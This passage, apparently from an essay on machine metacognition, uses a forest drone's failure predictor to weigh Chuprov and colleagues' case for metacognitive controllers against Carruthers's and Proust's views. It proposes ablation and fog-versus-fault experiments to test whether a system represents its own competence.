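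where loss measures mistakes, and α and β set how much the costs matter. Suppose a fifth of a drone's images are hard. A small network gets 5% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones wrong, and costs 1 unit per image. A large network gets 5% of both wrong and costs 10 units. With α = 0.02, the total is 0.22 for the small network alone and 0.25 for the large one alone. A controller that sends only the hard images to the large network brings it down to about 0.11, so it is worth having if its own overhead adds less than about 0.11.

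Chuprov and colleagues argue for building metacognitive controllers on grounds of efficiency, robustness and security. This is a good argument, and it would hold whether or not the controllers are aware of anything. They also find metacognitive features in federated learning, in which a server combines updates from many computers and can reject suspicious ones. Rejecting suspicious updates is far from anything a psychologist would call self-knowledge. Chuprov and colleagues accept that the signals that trigger a controller can be wrong, and list the study of such failures as an open challenge.

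### What would change the verdict

Part of this dispute is only about words. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers suggests that researchers drop the term "metacognition" and speak of *executive* processes, which monitor and control other processes, and *metarepresentational* ones, which represent them. More specific terms would also settle this part of the dispute for machines. If everyone called the forest predictor an image-quality estimator, the drone would work the same way. Similar renaming would remove Carruthers's reason to object to Chuprov and colleagues' controllers without changing the controllers themselves.

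The factual question is whether any state inside the machine represents the machine's own processing. One possible test is to remove the suspected self-monitor and see which abilities are lost. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) disables an artificial agent's model of itself to separate skill at the task from accurate confidence. Dehaene and colleagues cite a similar result in monkeys. When researchers inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys became worse at judging their own memory, but their memory did not get worse.

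The forest drone would pass this test too easily. Its vision software maps the trees just as well after an engineer switches off the failure predictor, but a car also drives just as well without its fuel light. The test shows that two functions are separate, but not that one represents the other.

A more revealing experiment would compare a hard scene with a damaged system. Suppose a drone flies once through fog and once in clear air with a fault in its vision software that causes as many errors as the fog did. It should look for clearer air in the fog, but land or ask for help when it has the fault, because every route is then risky. A drone that behaves correctly in both cases must be doing more than judging how hard the scene is.

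The forest predictor would fail this test because it would give low scores in clear air even if the software was working badly. An engineer could add a separate detector for a known fault, but, like a fuel light, it would report only that one condition. A single internal signal that distinguished the two situations, even for faults it had not been trained on, would be stronger evidence. Researchers could then raise that signal artificially while keeping the image and software the same. If the drone's choice of route, requests for help and stated confidence all changed together, the signal would be working as a general estimate of the drone's own competence.

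Both camps would count such a result in the drone's favour. Proust would look for a cue from inside the drone's processing. Carruthers would not insist on one, because he thinks people know their own minds largely by applying to themselves the skills they use to understand others. On his view, a drone that worked out from its record of mistakes that its vision was failing could still qualify, if it represented the failure as its own and not as a property of the fog.
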